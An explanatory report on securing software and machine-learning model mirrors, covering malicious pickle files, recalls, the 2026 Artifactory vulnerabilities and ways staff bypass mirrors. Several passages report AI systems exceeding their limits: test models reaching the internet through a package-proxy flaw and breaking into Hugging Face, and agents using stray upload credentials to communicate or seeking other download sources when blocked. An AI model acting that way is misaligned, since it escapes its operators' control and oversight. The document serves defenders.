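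Nguyen and colleagues also analysed how developers loaded the models in 1,156 Python files from 817 of the repositories. None of the recurring patterns they found included a hash or signature check. Some programs tested a condition before loading a model, but only to choose between models or to check whether a copy was already present.

The researchers counted 533 places where code used a method they considered vulnerable to load a model flagged for unsafe deserialisation. In 261 of these, the developer had turned off a safeguard or not turned it on. This probably overstates the current risk, because PyTorch now uses weights-only mode by default.

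### Recalling an artifact

If a mirror has served a model that turns out to be malicious, the organisation can recall it in five steps.

1. **Stop serving it.** The mirror should block the file's hash as well as its name, so that a renamed copy doesn't get through. A pull-through cache must also stop fetching the file from the public source, or it will download a new copy at the next request. Investigators may need the original, so the mirror should move it to restricted storage instead of deleting it.
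2. **Find the copies.** The mirror's logs show which machines downloaded the model, and bills of materials show which programs include it. Neither will reveal a copy that a developer passed to a colleague, so the organisation should also search its disks and container images for the hash.
3. **Find the models derived from it.** A search by hash will miss these, because fine-tuning, compressing or converting a model changes its files. The organisation has to follow its training records from each parent to its children, and then to their children.
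4. **Deal with the harm.** The right response depends on what was wrong, as described below.
5. **Check that the recall worked.** Someone should try to download the model through the mirror, and then watch the logs for machines that still request it.

If the model's pickle file contained malicious code, any machine that loaded it may be compromised, and the organisation should replace every credential stored on that machine. A fine-tuned version saved in safetensors format won't contain that code, but the organisation should consider whether the code could have altered the weights during training.

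If the weights themselves contain a backdoor, versions fine-tuned from them are suspect in any format, and the safest remedy is to retrain them from a clean parent. The same applies to models trained on a poisoned dataset, because removing the dataset from the mirror does not change what they have learned.

Hugging Face's records of parent models are not enough for step 3, because they are incomplete and cover only models on the site. An organisation therefore has to keep its own records for models that it fine-tunes privately.

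### Rescanning stored files

Many recalls will start with new information about a file that passed its first checks. To find known vulnerabilities, the mirror can compare its bills of materials with the public databases every day without opening any files. An improved malware or model scanner has to read the stored files again.

This takes little computing time. At the speeds Qin and colleagues measured, PickleScan could check 10,000 stored pickle files one after another in 35 minutes, and DITTO could do it in under 12 hours. Reviewing the results could take much longer. At the tools' measured false-positive rates, DITTO would flag about 70 of 10,000 harmless files, and PickleScan about 2,870.

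Most of those would be alarms that a reviewer had already cleared when the files first arrived. The mirror should therefore compare each new result with the previous one and send reviewers only the files whose results have changed. It can start with the models that run on machines with valuable credentials.

A changed scan result doesn't always justify an immediate recall, since the new alarm may be false. The mirror can block new downloads while someone examines the file. A service already using the file can keep running unless the alarm matches known malware or the service has access to something valuable.

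Rescans should also cover models that the organisation's own teams have fine-tuned, because these may never have gone through the mirror's admission checks and can inherit problems from the model they were based on. Hugging Face had not scanned most of the 24 models derived from the sentiment model in Nguyen and colleagues' example, and several of those it had scanned triggered warnings about their pickle imports.

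## What happens when the mirror is attacked or bypassed?

All the checks described so far depend on the organisation controlling its mirror and on staff downloading through it. In 2026 attackers took over some of the servers that organisations use as mirrors. Staff may also avoid a working mirror if it is slow or lacks what they need.

### Why attackers want a mirror

Build machines install whatever the mirror sends them, usually without human supervision. An attacker who controls the mirror can therefore put malicious code into many programs at once, as Smith (2026) explains in *More JFrog Artifactory Bugs Are Under Attack, and All Three Have Patches*.

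The mirror also stores credentials, which it may need to download from private registries or to get restricted models from Hugging Face. Release pipelines have other credentials for uploading the organisation's own packages. Machine-learning teams may keep unreleased models on the mirror too. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, includes an older flaw in JFrog's Artifactory because so many machine-learning teams use the product to store models and dependencies.

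In a closed network, the mirror is often the only machine connected to the internet. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing reached the internet through a flaw in a package proxy and then broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

### The Artifactory flaws of 2026

JFrog disclosed 43 flaws in Artifactory between July 27 and August 28, 2026. By mid-September, CISA had added four of them to its public list of flaws that attackers are known to be using.

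| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 27 | JFrog discloses 13 flaws. Some could give an ordinary user an administrator's powers. |
| August 12 | JFrog discloses 25 more. One could let an outsider put untrusted package content in the cache, and another could let a low-level user alter the cache's information about packages. |
| August 25 | JFrog discloses four more. |
| August 27 | CISA lists one of the August 12 flaws as exploited. |
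| August 28 | JFrog discloses CVE-2026-82329, which could give administrator access to someone with no account. |
| August 31 | Attackers start using CVE-2026-82329 and break into a server run by OpenInfra Europe. |
| September 2 | CISA lists CVE-2026-82329. |
| September 11 | CISA lists two more flaws, one disclosed in July and one on August 12. |
| September 15 | OpenInfra Europe discovers the breach. |

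JFrog fixed the copies of Artifactory it hosts for customers, but organisations that run their own servers had to upgrade them. A team that installed the August 25 fixes had to upgrade again three days later.

The security company Oligo had reported two of the flaws to JFrog on June 25. *JFrog Artifactory Flaws Enable Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Mascellino, 2026) says these two flaws let attackers change a package's metadata without changing the package itself. Metadata includes the address from which an installer downloads a file, so a mirror could hold a clean package and still direct users to a different one, and rescanning the stored files would not detect the change.

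Organizations had very little time to respond to CVE-2026-82329. JFrog disclosed it on a Friday, and attacks began the following Monday. Fastly's *CVE-2026-82329* describes a surge within 72 hours as attackers scanned the internet for vulnerable servers. On September 1, two government agencies issued warnings: Canada's Cyber Centre in *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) and France's CERT-FR in *Multiples vulnérabilités dans JFrog Artifactory*. CISA gave US federal agencies until September 5 to respond, five days after the attacks began.

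Severity ratings were a poor guide to which flaws attackers would use. The flaw CISA listed on August 27 scored only 5.3 out of 10, according to Everywan, a small technology firm. The Dutch cybersecurity agency, NCSC, gave its July 31 notice, *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026), normal priority. By September, attackers were combining a flaw from July with one from August to gain full control of servers, though JFrog had rated neither critical.

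Many organisations were slow to upgrade. The security company Wiz found that 49% of the Artifactory servers it scanned were still vulnerable to CVE-2026-82329 two weeks after the fix came out, according to Smith. For the two flaws that attackers combined, the figures were 59% after six weeks and 62% after a month. Wiz's scans may not represent all Artifactory users, and some of these servers were probably unreachable from the internet, though they would still have been exposed to anyone already inside the organisation's network.

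### The OpenInfra Europe breach

OpenInfra Europe is the regional branch of a foundation that supports open-source projects such as the cloud platform OpenStack. *OpenInfra Europe's JFrog Artifactory instance breached, packages potentially compromised* (Zorz, 2026) reports that attackers used CVE-2026-82329 to gain administrator access to OpenInfra Europe's Artifactory server on August 31. OpenInfra Europe found out 15 days later, when the server refused access to a legitimate user.

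It took the server offline and told everyone who had downloaded anything from it between August 28 and September 15 to stop using those files and remove them from their build systems. At the end of September it still had not established the full extent of the breach, so it is unclear whether the attackers altered any packages. Users could not safely wait for an answer, because anyone with administrator access could have replaced any file on the server.

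This server supplied files to people outside the organisation, which an internal mirror normally doesn't do. A breach of an internal mirror would leave the same uncertainty about every file it had served, however carefully staff had vetted the originals.

Wiz also found that attackers had left backdoors on some of the Artifactory servers they broke into, so an organisation that upgraded after the attacks began should check for signs of a break-in. If it finds any, the safest course is to build a new server, replace every credential the old one held, and compare the stored files with hashes kept elsewhere. An attacker could delete the mirror's own logs, so the mirror should copy them to another machine as it writes them.

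### Fast patching

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that speed of repair is now the most important factor in security, because AI models can find and combine flaws so quickly. It reports that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event in July, and recommends this as the new standard. JFrog has an interest in emphasising its customers' speed, since the flaws were in its own product, but the dates support its argument. An organisation that met the two-day standard for CVE-2026-82329 would have finished on Sunday, August 30, the day before the attacks began, though it would have needed staff who could upgrade the mirror at a weekend.

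A minimum release age should not apply to security fixes for the mirror itself. A seven-day wait would have held back the August 28 fix until September 4, four days after the attacks started. JFrog published a temporary change to the server's settings for teams that could not upgrade quickly.

According to Bissett (2026), in *JFrog Patched Every Supported Artifactory Branch in a Day*, JFrog supports each Artifactory version for 18 months, and versions 7.104 and older are on neither the list of affected versions nor the list of fixed ones. Administrators could wrongly conclude that those versions are safe. The oldest version with a fix, 7.111, lost support on October 23, so teams that chose it in August had less than two months before they needed to upgrade again.

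A hosted mirror avoids much of this work because the vendor installs the fixes. However, the organisation then depends on the vendor's security, and a network with no internet connection can't use a hosted service.

### Separating the parts of a mirror

Patching can't protect a mirror from a flaw that nobody has reported yet, but an organisation can limit the damage by dividing the mirror's work among separate machines.

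| Machine | What it can connect to | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Fetcher | Approved public sites and the quarantine area | It can add files to quarantine |
| Checker | The quarantine area and the server, but not the internet | It can approve files and copy them to the server |
| Server | Staff and build machines, but not the internet | It can't change the approved files |

With this arrangement, an attacker who takes over the server does not gain a route to the internet. An attacker who takes over the fetcher can add malicious files to quarantine, but those files still have to pass the checks before any user can install them.

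Artifactory's separate repositories for internal and public packages do not provide this protection if they are on one server, because an administrator of that server controls all of them. Separating the server from the fetcher also makes the first request for a new package slower, because the server can't fetch the package itself. It passes the name to the fetcher, and the user has to try again later.

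The checker needs isolation because scanners are also outside software. The March 2026 compromise of the Trivy scanner, which led to the theft of LiteLLM's credential, also affected the build systems of ownCloud, a maker of file-sharing software. ownCloud's *Security Notice* reports that the company shut down or isolated the affected systems and revoked all credentials known to be exposed. If the checker has no credentials and cannot reach the internet, a compromised scanner has little to steal and no easy way to send it out.

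### Accounts and permissions

Most people and build machines only need to download from the mirror, so their accounts should be read-only. A release pipeline needs permission to upload, but only to the repository for its own project. Each credential should expire after a short time. With these limits, someone who steals a build machine's credential can download packages until it expires but can't replace them.

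Ordinary accounts should not be able to write anywhere that other users or programs read from, unless the organisation reviews what they write there. JFrog warns that AI agents can use even a forgotten upload credential to share information with one another. The organisation can reduce this risk by deleting unused upload accounts and giving each agent its own temporary storage.

Administrators should also turn off anonymous access, which lets people use the mirror without logging in. According to the security company Foregenix, Artifactory allowed anonymous downloads by default before version 7.84.3. But permissions offer limited protection against flaws in the software that enforces them. One of the flaws that attackers used in September worked even with anonymous access turned off, and CVE-2026-82329 required no account. A firewall that lets only the organisation's own machines connect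 to the mirror would have kept out attackers scanning the internet.

### Checks that don't rely on the mirror

Pip normally compares each download with the hash in the mirror's file list. This catches accidental damage, but an attacker who controls the mirror can replace both the file and its hash. Hashes in a project's lockfile still catch the replacement, because the team stores them in its own code repository.

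A lockfile protects only the versions it recorded before the attack. A developer who updates it from a compromised mirror could record the hash of a malicious file. The checker should therefore sign a list of approved hashes and store it away from the server, and the tool that updates lockfiles should accept only hashes on that list.

A separate machine can also download the mirror's file lists and some of its files every day, as an ordinary user would, and compare them with the signed list. If an attacker changed many files, this check could reveal the breach within a day or so. It might miss a change to a single file, or one that the mirror served only to certain users.

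A compromised mirror could send different files even when a model is requested by its commit, so the machine that runs the model should check the organisation's signature before loading it. The signing key must not be on the mirror, or an attacker could sign a malicious model.

### When staff go around the mirror

Taking a compromised mirror offline stops builds, and people with deadlines may then download directly from PyPI or Hugging Face. To prevent this, the organisation can keep a second copy of its approved files on a machine with different credentials, and practise switching to it. If possible, the second machine should run different software, so that one flaw doesn't affect both.

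Staff may also bypass a mirror that is working normally. In *How to handle Security blocking PyPi.org*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, a developer whose company had blocked PyPI described downloading each package by hand. When an installation failed because a dependency was missing, the developer downloaded that too and tried again, which they called "very painful". For transformers and its 16 dependencies, this would mean downloading at least 17 files. If a wheel didn't work, the developer ran the setup script from the source package, which is one of the riskiest ways to install unvetted code. They had also considered copying packages from a home computer, but the company blocked that too.

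In a later post, the developer reported that the company already had an Artifactory mirror and that they only needed to give pip its address. This is one person's account, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. The company could have avoided it by setting the address on every machine before blocking PyPI.

The command the developer posted also included `--trusted-host`, which makes pip accept a server without a valid security certificate. Someone else on the network could then impersonate the mirror. Installing the mirror's certificate on staff machines removes the need for this setting.

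Survey evidence on bypass is weak. JFrog (2026) commissioned a survey of 1,508 IT professionals at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. 97% of organisations said they had certified model governance, yet 53% self-host models from sources where researchers have found malicious files. JFrog, which sells products for closing the gap, presents this as a gap between confidence and control. But the sources include public model hubs, so the 53% could include organisations that download from Hugging Face through a well-run mirror. The survey suggests that many companies have a policy on models but not all the tools to enforce it, since only 40% had adopted tools to detect malicious packages.

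### The cost of slow approvals

Approval times can rise sharply when reviewers are busy. Suppose that one reviewer works 40 hours a week, a review takes an hour on average, and requests arrive at random. A simple model of queues gives the average time from request to decision:

time = review time ÷ (1 − share of the reviewer's hours in use)

| Requests a week | Share of hours in use | Average time to a decision |
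|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 2 working hours |
| 35 | 87.5% | 8 working hours |
| 38 | 95% | 20 working hours |

False alarms add to this queue. At the rates measured earlier, PickleScan would raise about three a week for an organisation that takes in 50 pickle files a month. If each took an hour to clear, they would increase the load from 35 requests a week to 38, and the average wait from one working day to two and a half. A scanner that raised fewer false alarms could shorten the wait for every request, including those for ordinary packages.

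Organisations can also share package reviews. A participant in the forum thread asked whether several companies could maintain one list of vetted packages, since each now repeats the same investigations. Another pointed to Google's Assured Open Source Software, a service that supplies packages Google has checked. An organisation that uses such a service has to trust the provider's checks, but its reviewers have more time for packages the service lacks.

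### The cost of large models

For model files, copying alone can cause the delay. Transferring a 70 GB model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over nine minutes at best. If the mirror downloads and scans the whole file before passing it on, the first user waits for two transfers, or nearly 19 minutes, plus the scan, while a direct download needs only one transfer. Later users also wait for only one, and if ten people want the model, the organisation downloads 70 GB from the internet instead of 700 GB.

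The mirror also needs a lot of storage. Twenty such models take up 1.4 TB, or 2.8 TB if the mirror converts them all from pickle and keeps the originals. If the mirror stored a full copy for each new commit, a change to the chat template alone would add 70 GB. A mirror that identifies files by hash can store the weights once and add only the new template, which is usually a few kilobytes.

An administrator who sets a low limit on file size to save money will push staff to download files directly. A better way to save money would be to delete models that nobody has used for a long time, but keep their hashes and approval records. If someone needs one again, the mirror can download it and use the hash to check that it is the same file. This doesn't work if the publisher has deleted the model, so the mirror should keep any model that the organisation would need to rebuild a product.

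### Blocking direct downloads

A firewall can stop direct downloads by refusing connections to public registries and model hubs. This makes sense if staff have a working mirror to use instead. Hash checks stop a swapped file, but they can't help a developer who chooses a malicious package in the first place. One forum participant called blocking all of PyPI an overreaction, arguing that hash checks would stop the kind of attack under discussion.

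Build machines are the easiest to restrict because they need few outside services. A firewall can block every connection except those to the mirror and a short list of approved addresses. Developers' laptops are harder to restrict, since people use them for research and take them home. The organisation can block known registries on the laptop, including the separate servers that host their files, so the block applies on any network. GitHub is a common gap because developers need it and pip can install packages directly from it.

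The block on direct downloads should start as a trial that records them without stopping them. The organisation can use the records to find packages and models missing from the mirror, and add them before it enforces the block. Afterwards, it can check for downloads that still bypass the mirror by comparing the hashes in its bills of materials with the mirror's download logs. If a product contains a public package that the mirror never served, that package must have bypassed the mirror.

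Written instructions are not enough for AI agents, which may look for another source when a download fails. JFrog advises organisations to assume that agents will find and use anything they can reach. An agent's machine should therefore have the same strict limits as a build machine.

### Exemptions and service targets

Some requests can't wait for a full review. A researcher may want to try a new model for one afternoon and never use it again. The organisation can offer a separate repository of unreviewed files that only isolated machines can reach. These machines hold no credentials or private data and have no route into products. If the experiment succeeds, the model goes through the normal review before anyone uses it elsewhere.

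Other exemptions should name one file by its hash, the machines that may use the file, the person who approved the exemption and the date the exemption expires. The file should still come through the mirror, so that the organisation has a copy and can recall it. Opening the firewall to all of Hugging Face for one project would let in far more than the project needs, and people may forget to close it again.

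Published service targets tell staff how long they will wait. An organisation might aim to give automatic decisions within an hour, review urgent security fixes within four hours, and answer other requests within one working day. With a target of one working day, the reviewer in the example above could handle about 35 requests a week, so a team that expected more would need a second reviewer or fewer false alarms. The organisation should track its slowest decisions as well as the average, because one developer who waits two weeks has a strong reason to bypass the mirror. Overdue requests should go to another reviewer, because approving them automatically would let an attacker get a file in by submitting it during a busy week.
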